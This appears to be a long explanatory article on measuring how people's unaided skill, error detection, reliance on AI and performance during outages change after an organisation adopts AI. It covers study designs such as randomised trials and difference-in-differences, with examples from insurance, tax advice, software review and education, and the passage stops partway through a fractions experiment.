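# Measuring how people change when they work with AI: unaided skill, error detection, reliance and performance in outages

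## Why the output of people and AI together does not show how the people are changing

When an organisation starts using an AI system, the people who work with it change. They practise some skills less, learn how often the system errs, and adjust how closely they check it. The organisation usually measures what the people and the system produce together, such as the share of cases they decide correctly or the number of reports they finish in a week. Measuring how the people change requires separate tests, in which they work without the AI or review material with planted errors.

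Suppose a team of insurance assessors decides claims with the help of an AI system. Audits in January and December both find that the team decides 95% of claims correctly. Over the same year, the assessors' accuracy without the AI falls from 85% to 78%, but nobody notices because they are never tested without it.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the AI is right on a share *p* of claims, the assessors keep a share *k* of its correct answers, and they correct a share *c* of its wrong ones. Their assisted accuracy *A* is then

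*A* = *p* × *k* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Assume for simplicity that the assessors keep every correct AI answer, so *k* is 1. In January the AI gets 920 of 1,000 claims right and the assessors correct 30 of its 80 errors, for a total of 950 correct. During the year the supplier ships a better model, which gets 940 right. The assessors now correct only 10 of its 60 errors, so the total is still 950. *A* is unchanged, even though the share of errors the assessors catch has dropped from 37.5% to about 17%.

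Unaided accuracy does not appear in the equation. It probably affects *c*, since a person needs some knowledge of claims to spot a wrong answer, but the link is loose. If the AI gets right the 70 claims in every thousand that the assessors can no longer decide alone, *A* stays at 95% even with the same model and the same checking. The loss shows only when the AI gets such a claim wrong or is down. A steady 95% is not evidence of decline either, because it is equally consistent with the assessors having improved.

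### Four measurements of the people

Unaided performance is how well a person does a task with the AI system switched off. An organisation that measures it before introducing the AI can compare later unaided scores with that baseline and with the scores of people who did not use the AI. This comparison shows retained capability, meaning whether people can still do the work themselves. It helps the organisation decide how much practice without the AI to schedule and whether new staff should learn the task by hand first. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concluded that researchers should measure clinicians' assisted and unassisted performance directly, since an accurate model does not guarantee a better clinician. One study in the review found that doctors' unassisted detection of precancerous growths in colonoscopy fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after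 routine AI use, though Sánchez rates the evidence of such harm as limited.

A seeded error is one that someone deliberately places in the work people review, to see whether they catch it. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that they flag. Signal detection theory uses the two rates together to distinguish reviewers who can tell faulty items from sound ones from those who just flag a lot. An organisation needs these results before it counts human review of every item as a safeguard. If reviewers miss most seeded errors, it may have to give each reviewer fewer items or add a different kind of check.

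How often people agree with an AI means little unless the cases where the AI was right are separated from those where it was wrong. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect output, under-reliance is rejecting correct output, and appropriate reliance is accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. Two common ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), make this separation for cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree. An organisation can use the results to decide whether to encourage more or less reliance on the AI. Training people to be more cautious will help a team that accepts everything, but it will make things worse in a team that already rejects good advice.

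Fallback performance is how well a team keeps working when its AI system is unavailable. It depends on individual skill, staffing, whether the old procedures still exist and how fast the queue grows. Measuring it helps an organisation judge how long an outage it can withstand and how much manual capacity it must keep paying for. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, called for a process to map which downstream work would suffer if an AI system degraded or failed. Its committee also found little research or guidance on evaluating human-AI teams at the limits of what their AI can do.

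### Where the concern comes from

Bainbridge raised this concern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed process plants and flight decks where engineers had automated normal running and left a human operator to step in when something went wrong. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks nobody knows how to automate. The operator then has two jobs, watching the system and taking over from it, and automation undermines both.

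Taking over requires skills that fade without use. In Bainbridge's account, an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated process may now be an inexperienced one. This loss of a skill a person once had is now called deskilling. Operators are also likely to have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge saw a further problem for newcomers, because knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through use and feedback. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

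Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the practice work. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* traces the term to a May 2026 Perspective in *Nature Medicine* about trainee doctors, which states that direct evidence from medical training is absent. A baseline test can reveal deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already had, because later scores can be compared with it. Trainees who never learnt the task have no meaningful earlier score, so the only useful comparison is with people who learnt it without the AI.

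Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If engineers installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and uses more information than a person can, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

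She also observed that manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly starts without that knowledge. A person could therefore do well in a scheduled test without the AI and still do badly at the start of a real outage, so fallback performance needs its own test.

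Bainbridge recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, practice on a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training. She also advised against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Anyone who plants errors in AI output has to address that objection.

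Her paper is an argument based on studies of plant operators and of vigilance, and not all of it applies to office work. A lawyer who reviews AI drafts all day always has something to read, so the half-hour limit may not apply to her. The argument about practice applies much more directly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article of July 2026, restates it for AI, saying that overseers stay competent by practising the work, which the AI now does. The article's example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts instead of drafting them is an illustration, not a measured case.

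Later experiments tested how well people check automated output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow that output without adequate checking. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, define it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong flag or recommendation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both in people who prescribed drugs with the help of computer alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. For anyone who relies on human review, the most important result is that when the software failed to give an alert it should have given, its users missed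 28.7% more errors than people who had no alert software.

Complacency is closely related. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions broadly agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than they should, and performance fails as a result. Researchers have seen complacency in experts as well as novices, and it is more likely when the system is highly reliable. This last finding makes the invented example more plausible, because the assessors checked less as the model improved.

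Cognitive offloading is a broader and more neutral term for handing mental work to an external tool, such as written notes or a calculator. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe it as sensible when doing the work in one's head would take more effort than using the tool. It becomes a concern when people hand over work that also gave them the practice they needed to maintain a skill.

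None of these terms refers to trust, although people often talk as if they did. Trust is an attitude, which researchers can ask about in a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, namely whether someone followed the output. The two do not always match. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often choose to rely on automation they know to be flawed to save mental effort for other tasks, and that they also tend to underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is. A tired reviewer may distrust the AI and approve its output anyway. Because a survey that finds healthy scepticism among staff does not show how they behave late in the working day, the measurements concern reliance.

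### Output figures at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity within twelve months with the help of AI. The measure of productivity was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

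| Measure | Earlier level | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests authored per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The first row shows output rising to 2.09 times the baseline. Part of that rise reflects company-wide trends, and the researchers' main estimate of the gain within developers is 1.46 times. They call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell six points. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. A management report based on these figures would state that output had doubled and quality had held, and all its numbers would be correct.

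The lower rows would probably not be in that report. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without any comment. He et al. point out that a steady merge rate means little once review has become lenient or automated, and that the share of reverted changes doesn't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. They interpret their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

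The table does not prove that these developers lost skill or stopped caring. An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading. When the researchers compared AI-authored changes with others by the same author in the same month, and adjusted for size, the AI-authored ones drew about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. The company may also have reasonably decided to save its reviewers for the changes that needed them. Pull-request histories and tool logs cannot settle the question, because they contain no test of what a developer can write without the AI and no count of the errors that a reviewer could have caught but missed.

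A larger set of pull requests shows a similar split between whether people review code and how closely they review it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Humans other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, and this share held steady. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of change, which the paper suggests may mean that reviewers are paying less attention. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, and only a test with known errors could distinguish the two explanations.

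### Self-reports and usage dashboards

Asking people how well they are doing with AI is easier than testing them, but they can misjudge their own performance by a wide margin. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT open beside each question. On average, they solved 12.98 and believed they had solved 16.50. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI judged their scores slightly less accurately. The researchers repeated the study with 452 people, offering money for accurate self-assessment, and found the same pattern.

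The same 246 participants estimated that they would have solved an average of 11.61 problems without ChatGPT. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who did the same problems without assistance solved an average of 9.45. The gap is only a hint that the participants overestimated their unaided skill, because the two groups were different people and nobody tested the 246 without ChatGPT. It is still a reason to be wary of relying on a staff survey that asks "could you do this alone?"

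Self-reports can also be too low. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants underestimated their scores on a final test by an average of 0.93 of a question in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI only. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. An organisation therefore cannot correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount.

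People also misjudge how much they use AI and how much they gain from it. When Yu and colleagues offered an AI chatbot for simple tasks such as arithmetic, participants used it on 47% of the tasks, while a separate group had predicted 33%. Participants expected the AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed people who use AI at work in May and found a median self-reported speed-up of threefold. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any subgroup, and METR suspects they had in mind earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual gains.

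Usage dashboards draw on logs, so they do not depend on people's memory. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the logs recorded which developers used the AI tools, how many AI-written lines they accepted and how much they spent. Monthly spending on one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Such data show how much each person used the AI, which researchers need to know to study its effects, but not whether the person was right to accept what it produced.

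In January the invented assessors overrode the AI on 30 of 1,000 claims, so a dashboard would report an acceptance rate of 97%. In December they overrode it on 10, and the rate rose to 99%. They also let through a larger share of the AI's errors, 50 of 60 in December compared with 50 of 80 in January. A manager who knows that the supplier has shipped a better model will still find the higher acceptance rate reassuring, because a better model would justify some increase. Finding the missed errors requires someone to establish the right answer to each claim and keep the AI's original answer on file beside the assessor's final one.

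## How to tell an effect of the AI from other changes

Suppose an accounting firm tests how well its tax advisers work without AI. They average 80 out of 100 just before the firm introduces an AI system and 74 a year later. The effect of the AI is the difference between 74 and the score the same advisers would have reached by then if they had not used it. Nobody can observe that hypothetical score, so the firm has to estimate it from other people or other periods.

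The four measurements need slightly different comparisons. For unaided performance, the firm needs to know how the advisers would have scored after a year of ordinary work without the AI. For seeded errors, it needs to know what hit rate and false-alarm rate the same reviewers would have had after a year of checking colleagues' work instead of AI output. For reliance, the firm can find out whether long use has changed how people respond by comparing long-term users with people who have just started using the same version of the AI on the same cases. People who have never had an AI can't serve as the comparison, because they have no AI answers to agree with. For fallback performance, the firm can compare the team with one that has the same workload and staffing but never handed the work over.

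### Random assignment

The best estimate of the AI's effect comes from choosing at random who gets it. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so the group without the AI shows how the other group would have scored without it. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes this as the most robust way to evaluate an AI tool.

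Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they learnt about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. Everyone then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the immediate test, and the gain was still there after a week. Because access was random, keener students choosing to use AI cannot explain the gain. The study is weak evidence about the effects of using AI at work for years, but it shows that the effect on unaided skill can be positive.

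A protocol for claim-checking takes the same approach further. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a way to test whether people judge claims better on their own after practising with AI. Everyone takes a baseline test without AI, and a lottery then divides them into four groups:

- One group sees the AI's verdict and explanation before judging each claim.
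- Another sees the evidence and must make an initial judgment before the AI's verdict appears.
- A third practises on comparable claims without AI.
- The last spends the same amount of time on an unrelated activity.

After a delay (for example, one to two weeks), everyone judges new claims without AI. Reusing old claims would partly test memory, and testing immediately could pick up effects that soon wear off.

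Trattner defines two quantities. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) concerns what people keep:

ETE = delayed score after AI practice − delayed score after the comparison activity

Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) concerns how much the AI helps at the moment of use. Shortly after the practice, researchers switch the AI on or off at random for a fresh set of claims:

TRC = score with the AI − score without it

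In Trattner's invented example, delayed accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without AI and 60% after no practice. The TRC is 20 points. The ETE is zero compared with practice without AI and +10 points compared with no practice. If the figures are precise enough, people learned as much from practice with AI as from practice without it, even though they still do much better with the tool. A large drop when someone switches the AI off is therefore not evidence of lost skill.

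Trattner also describes a study that fell short of this design. The researchers randomly assigned 552 American adults to one of the two AI formats or to practice with sources, and 474 returned for a delayed test after a median of eight days. In the earlier test of the AI's immediate benefit, participants always had the AI for the first four claims and never for the last four. Accuracy fell by 19.4 points in one AI group and 27.7 in the other, but tiredness could explain some of the drop. The delayed test did not show whether either AI format was better. Because every group practised, the study also could not show whether anyone had learnt anything. The protocol is a proposal, and Trattner says its categories still need testing.

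In a workplace, people in the group without AI may get its answers from colleagues who have it. A firm can reduce this by assigning whole offices to each group instead of individuals, but it then needs more offices to get a precise result.

### Staggered introduction across teams

Few organisations can withhold a tool from half their staff indefinitely, but many can introduce it to everyone in stages. A firm that can train two teams a month can draw lots for the order and test every team at regular intervals. The teams still waiting show what would have happened without the AI. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, showed that when adoption dates are random, comparing how the groups change gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average effect.

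The comparison between teams that use the AI and teams still waiting for it ends when the last team starts. If every team starts within nine months, the firm will not detect a skill loss that takes two years to appear. To detect it, the firm would need some teams to wait longer.

The choice of comparison teams can also bias the results. A common regression adjusts for each team's usual level and for each period, but it uses early adopters as a comparison for later ones. If the early adopters are still losing skill, their decline makes the later teams look better than they are. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, used an estimator designed for staggered adoption because of this kind of bias. A simpler precaution is to compare each team only with teams that have not yet started using AI.

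### Before and after, with a comparison group

Managers have often already decided who gets the AI, so the best available comparison is a group that did not get it. For example, some of the firm's advisers might have taken the same tests without ever receiving the AI.

| Group | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| Non-users | 80 | 82 | +2 |

The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change among non-users from the change among users:

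Effect = (74 − 80) − (82 − 80) = −6 − 2 = −8

The users' fall of six points understates the effect of the AI. Non-users gained two points, perhaps because they had seen a similar test before, and users would presumably have gained two points as well without the AI.

The estimate also has a margin of error. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 8 points and each group has 30 people, the standard error is √(8²/30 + 8²/30), or about 2.1, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to −4. With eight people in each group, the interval runs from about −17 to +1, so the firm could not rule out that the AI had no effect. Both intervals assume that advisers' scores change independently, but advisers in one office share a manager and a workload, which usually makes the real uncertainty larger.

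The calculation relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that the average gap between the groups would have stayed constant without the treatment (*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, 2026). The groups can start at different levels.

Researchers can partly check the parallel trends assumption with scores from before the change. Egami and Yamauchi (2021), in *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs*, give this as one reason to collect several earlier measurements, which can also make the estimate more precise and allow for a weaker assumption about trends.

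Suppose the firm had also tested everyone a year before the baseline, when the future users averaged 83 and the non-users 80. The users were already losing three points a year relative to the non-users. If that trend had continued without the AI, they would have been three points behind at the final test. They were eight behind, so the estimated effect of the AI is only five points. *Beyond Parallel Trends* develops this idea by projecting the earlier gap forward along a line or a curve. With only two earlier tests, however, one unusual result can change the projection a lot.

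Finding no earlier difference between the groups does not prove the parallel-trends assumption. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examined whether an online consultation system changed antibiotic prescribing. Among late adopters, the researchers found no evidence of an effect in the year before adoption, a normally reassuring result. But when they allowed for a linear difference in trends between the groups, extrapolated from the earlier data, they could no longer conclude that the system had a significant effect. Staggered adoption makes some versions of the assumption partly testable, according to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025), but the assumption is untestable when everyone in the treated group starts at once.

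Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used difference-in-differences to analyse data on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. About 80% of the students had started using AI by June 2025, at different times and by their own choice. The researchers compared the change in each new user's closed-book exam scores with the change among students who never adopted AI. Users' scores on monthly exams fell by 20% of the baseline average within six months. The full loss on entrance exams took about two years to appear.

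Before adoption, the two groups' scores were almost identical and moved in parallel. Teachers might have made exams easier as their classes fell behind, so the researchers also checked county-wide exams and found a similar decline. A harder problem is that a student who falls ill or loses interest may start using AI and stop studying at the same time. Parallel scores in the past cannot rule this out. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who weren't using AI had scores fall that much over six months. Such events are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though they could explain part of it. Another limitation is that students reported their own adoption dates.

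### Before and after alone

Without a comparison group, the firm knows only that its advisers' scores fell from 80 to 74. Anything else that changed during the year could have caused the drop. The colonoscopy study in which doctors' unassisted detection fell after routine AI use has the same weakness.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long experiment on fake news. In sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with an AI chatbot that tried to steer them to the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points while people were using it. On the new items they judged alone, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because participants missed more fakes.

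The unaided judgments at the start of each session give less clear evidence of a loss of skill. They were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95% confidence interval from −15.3 to +1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that the sharper decline after using the chatbot came at least partly from short-term dependence or tiredness. Participants may also have grown bored with the study, and the later sessions were slightly longer, with six items to judge at the end instead of four.

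All participants used the chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether people doing the same task for a month without AI would have declined too. They acknowledge this limitation, and Trattner makes the same criticism. The analysis also included only 67 of the 105 recruits, because 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. The experiment gives a good reason to run a controlled study, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline.

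### Other explanations for a change in scores

Practice on the test can hide a loss of skill. If the advisers see the same tax problems twice, they may remember some answers, and even with new problems they will know the format. A comparison group that takes the tests equally often helps to remove this effect. If the second test uses new problems, they may be harder than the first set, so the firm can give half the advisers in each group set A first and the other half set B, then swap the sets at the next test.

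Regression to the mean occurs when the firm picks people because of an unusually high or low score. Part of any extreme score is luck, which is unlikely to repeat. Suppose the average is 80, the correlation between two tests is 0.6, and the firm gives the AI first to advisers who scored 92. Even if nothing changes, their expected score next time is 80 + 0.6 × (92 − 80), or about 87. The firm would see a five-point fall and might blame the AI. Comparing them with advisers who scored low would exaggerate the apparent harm, since low scorers tend to rise. The firm should choose pilot users on some other basis, or retest them after choosing them and use the second score as the baseline.

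When the firm uses results from real work instead of a fixed test, a change in the mix of cases can look like a change in skill. Suppose unaided advisers get 90% of simple tax returns right and 70% of complex ones. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy is 80%. If the AI now handles many simple returns by itself and only a fifth of the advisers' remaining work is simple, their accuracy falls to 74% with no change in skill. The firm can detect this by comparing accuracy before and after the change separately for simple and complex returns.

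Staff turnover can also change a team's average score even if no individual's skill changes. If two advisers who score 90 leave a team of ten and two who score 70 replace them, the average falls by four points. To estimate the AI's effect on people's skills, the firm should follow the same individuals over time. The current team's average still matters for fallback performance, because those people will do the work in an outage.

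The AI may change during the study. If the supplier releases a model whose errors are rarer and harder to spot, reviewers will catch a smaller share of them even if their skill is the same. The effect of AI use on unaided skill may also change. Strömberg and colleagues found that the exam penalty after five months of AI use fell from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, which they take as a sign that students or teachers were adapting. The firm should record the model version for every result. For tests of error detection or reliance, it can show everyone the same stored AI outputs.

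People also behave differently when they know they are being observed. Advisers may check a return much more carefully during a test than during ordinary work. If both groups are equally aware of the test, part of this effect cancels out when they are compared. It does not cancel if managers have told the AI users that they suspect a loss of skill, because some will study beforehand. Both groups should get the same invitation and the same advance notice.

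### People who refuse to work without the AI

A comparison group does not help if the people most affected by the AI never take the test. Suppose the 74 in the example is the average of 20 AI users: 15 who score 77 and five who rely heavily on the AI and score 65. If those five decline the unaided test, the measured average rises to 77. Assuming all 20 started at about 80, the estimated effect shrinks from −8 to −5.

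METR encountered a similar problem when it measured how AI affects software developers' speed. Its study from early 2025 had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and the task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

In February 2026, METR reported that this experiment gave an unreliable signal of AI's effect. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of its developers said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

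In the data METR did collect, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among developers from the original study and 4% less among new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were likely to be those for which AI helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, explored how much this could matter by deliberately using values that favoured a large speed-up. The result was 20%, compared with the experiment's overall estimate of 6%.

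How dropout affects a study depends on whether it happens before or after random assignment. Tasks that developers withheld before assignment did not make the comparison unfair, but the remaining tasks no longer represented normal work. Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This can bias the comparison, because the two sets of completed tasks may differ in difficulty. The randomised experiments on mathematics and reading by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern because exclusions were unequal between groups.

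METR was measuring speed, and its developers' refusals to work without AI do not show that they had lost skill. A very capable developer may just find such work tedious. But an organisation that tests unaided skill should expect similar refusals, and it cannot assume that people who refuse are like those who agree.

The simplest remedy is to make the test short and hold it during everyone's paid working hours. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants don't choose. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, which would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but it expects that even more developers would refuse to take part under that design.

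When some results are still missing, Trattner recommends estimating the effect for everyone in the original groups, including those who did not return. The estimate then depends on assumptions about the missing scores, so researchers should report how it changes under different ones. If the five absent advisers could have scored anywhere between 50 and 80, the average for all 20 lies between about 70 and 78, and the estimated effect is between about −12 and −4. The firm still finds a decline but is much less sure of its size. Equal dropout rates would not rule out bias, because different kinds of people may have left each group.

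### When the AI is already in use and no baseline exists

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises organisations to consider evaluation as early as possible when designing an AI project. An organisation that has already introduced the AI has four main options, each suited to a somewhat different question.

An organization can test new hires before they get access to the AI, then randomly choose some of them to learn the work without AI for the first six months. Testing both groups later without AI shows whether early AI use slows learning. This is a good test for never-skilling, but it reveals little about what experienced staff have lost. Comparing new hires with experienced staff would not help much either, because they differ in far more than AI use.

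Teams that do not use the AI yet can serve as a comparison group. Suppose they average 82 on an unaided test today and the AI users average 74. The eight-point gap may have existed before the AI was introduced, so the firm should look for evidence about both groups from before then, such as results from professional exams. Testing the teams without AI also provides a baseline for them if they adopt it later.

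Archived work may provide a baseline even if nobody planned one. In the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, the local education bureau surveyed students in June 2025 about when they had started using AI. The researchers combined the answers with exam results the bureau already had. The accounting firm could compare tax returns that its advisers prepared before the AI arrived with similar returns that the same people prepare unaided now. The markers should not know which returns are old. Even so, the advisers may have had more time or help from colleagues when they prepared the original returns.

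Finally, the firm can randomly assign some advisers to work without AI for a period, perhaps two months, and then give everyone an unaided test. If the advisers who went without AI do better, practice has restored some skill or prevented further loss. If they do no better, they may have lost no skill, or two months may have been too short to recover what they lost. The final test is essential because comparing the quality of work with and without AI during the two months would show only how much the tool helps. Trattner warns against withdrawing assistance from real high-stakes decisions if people would normally be entitled to it, and recommends using simulations or past cases instead.

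## Testing unaided performance in randomised experiments

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the result also depends on how well the researchers design the test. If people who have worked with an AI score lower without it than people who never had it, they may have lost a skill, never learnt it or stopped trying. A badly designed test can produce the same gap even if none of these has happened.

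### Building and running the test

The accounting firm would start by deciding which skills its tax advisers must keep, which probably don't include everything the AI can now do. It could narrow the choice by asking what advisers would have to decide themselves if the system were down, and what they must know to notice when it is wrong. Shen and Tamkin (2026) made such a choice when they tested software developers in an experiment for Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Most of their questions tested finding errors in code, reading it and understanding the concepts behind it, because people need those skills to oversee AI-written code. They gave less weight to writing code because they expect details such as function syntax to matter less as AI tools spread.

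Next, the firm needs several sets of tasks that are equally hard and share no questions. It can write a template, such as a client who sells a house after renting it out, and change the dates and amounts. *Designing Against Deskilling* generated fraction problems in this way. Its final test required the same operations as the practice problems but used new numbers, so remembering an old answer did not help. If half of each group takes the sets in one order and the other half takes them in the opposite order, any remaining difference in difficulty cancels out.

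A test also needs enough tasks. If an adviser gets each task right with probability *p*, the standard error of their score on *m* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). For an adviser who gets 75% right in the long run, the standard error is 25 percentage points with three tasks and about 10 with twenty. Short tests can still be useful for comparing large groups, because individual luck averages out. But a manager cannot tell from even a twenty-task test whether one adviser has slipped from 80% to 74%.

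Everyone should take one set before anybody uses the AI. A randomised experiment can work without this baseline, but the baseline shows who could not do the task to begin with, and it makes the estimate more precise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points at the usual 5% significance level, the firm needs roughly

*n* = 15.7 × *s*² × (1 − *r*²) / *d*²

people in each group, where *s* is the standard deviation of scores between people and *r* is the correlation between baseline and final scores. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the firm wants to detect a difference of 5. Without a baseline it needs about 63 advisers per group. With a baseline that has a correlation of 0.6 with the final test, it needs about 40. The baseline must be hard enough to separate strong advisers from weak ones, or the correlation will be low and the test will add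 little.

When the period of AI use ends, the firm switches the system off and has to stop people from using another one. Contractor and Reyes put two supervisors in each room and later asked students whether they had broken the rules. About 5% of the students who had learnt without AI broke them during the session, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher among those who had learnt with AI. They estimated that cheating could explain up to a third of the AI group's advantage on the immediate test. Cheating in an unsupervised test at home could hide a real loss of skill. The advisers should, however, keep the calculators and tax manuals they would have in an outage.

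Graders should not know who wrote an answer, whether the writer had used AI, or whether the answer comes from the first or last test. This matters most for written work, where graders have room for judgment. Contractor and Reyes recruited 311 graders with postgraduate degrees and had three or four of them mark each essay without that information.

The last step is a second unaided test after a delay, with new tasks. Contractor and Reyes waited a week on average. They didn't tell students that another assessment was coming, and only 5% said they had looked up anything else about the topic in the meantime. In a firm, advisers will usually go back to using the AI between the two tests, so the firm should record how much they use it. Otherwise, the firm may mistake the effect of two more weeks of AI use for a lasting effect of the first period.

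### Lost skill, lower effort and disruption

Suppose the AI users score an average of 8 points lower than the comparison group on their first unaided test. They may have lost some skill, or missed the chance to learn it. They may also know how to do the work but try less hard, because a calculation that the AI did in seconds now seems tedious. Or suddenly losing a familiar tool may have disrupted how they work. For example, an adviser who always starts by reading the AI's draft needs a little time to remember how to start with an empty form.

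The delayed retest is the main check for skill that was lost or never learned. Forgotten tax rules don't come back by themselves in two weeks, but tiredness and surprise should wear off. If the gap is still 8 points at the retest, a real difference in skill is more likely but not certain, because someone who finds unaided work tedious today may find it just as tedious two weeks later.

Paying participants for accuracy helps to identify low effort. The firm can choose half of each group at random and offer them a bonus for every correct answer. If the gap between AI users and non-users is 8 points without the bonus and 5 with it, about 3 points come from low effort that the bonus can correct. Because this estimate compares two gaps, each based on half the people, the firm would need four times as many participants to make it as precise as the estimate of the overall gap. A small firm would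 do better to pay everyone for accuracy, which reduces the effort problem but doesn't measure it.

To account for the disruption of switching to work without AI, the firm can give everyone a few unscored tasks without AI just before the test. It can also check whether the gap shrinks between the first scored tasks and the last. The warm-up has to be short, because a full day of unaided practice might restore the skill the firm wants to measure. Shen and Tamkin's developers did a ten-minute coding exercise without AI, but it came before the AI-assisted task, so it could not help them readjust before the quiz.

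Whether the firm should remove the effects of effort and disruption depends on the decision it faces. If it is planning for an outage, it can leave them in, because clients will suffer whether an adviser has forgotten the rules or gives up. It should remove them when deciding whether to pay for retraining, because a course in tax law will not help an adviser who already knows the rules.

### Fractions and reading after a few minutes with AI

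*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 American adults worked on fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. The control group did all 15 without help. People in both groups could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

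On the final three problems, AI users solved 57% and controls solved 74%. AI users skipped 20% and controls 11%.

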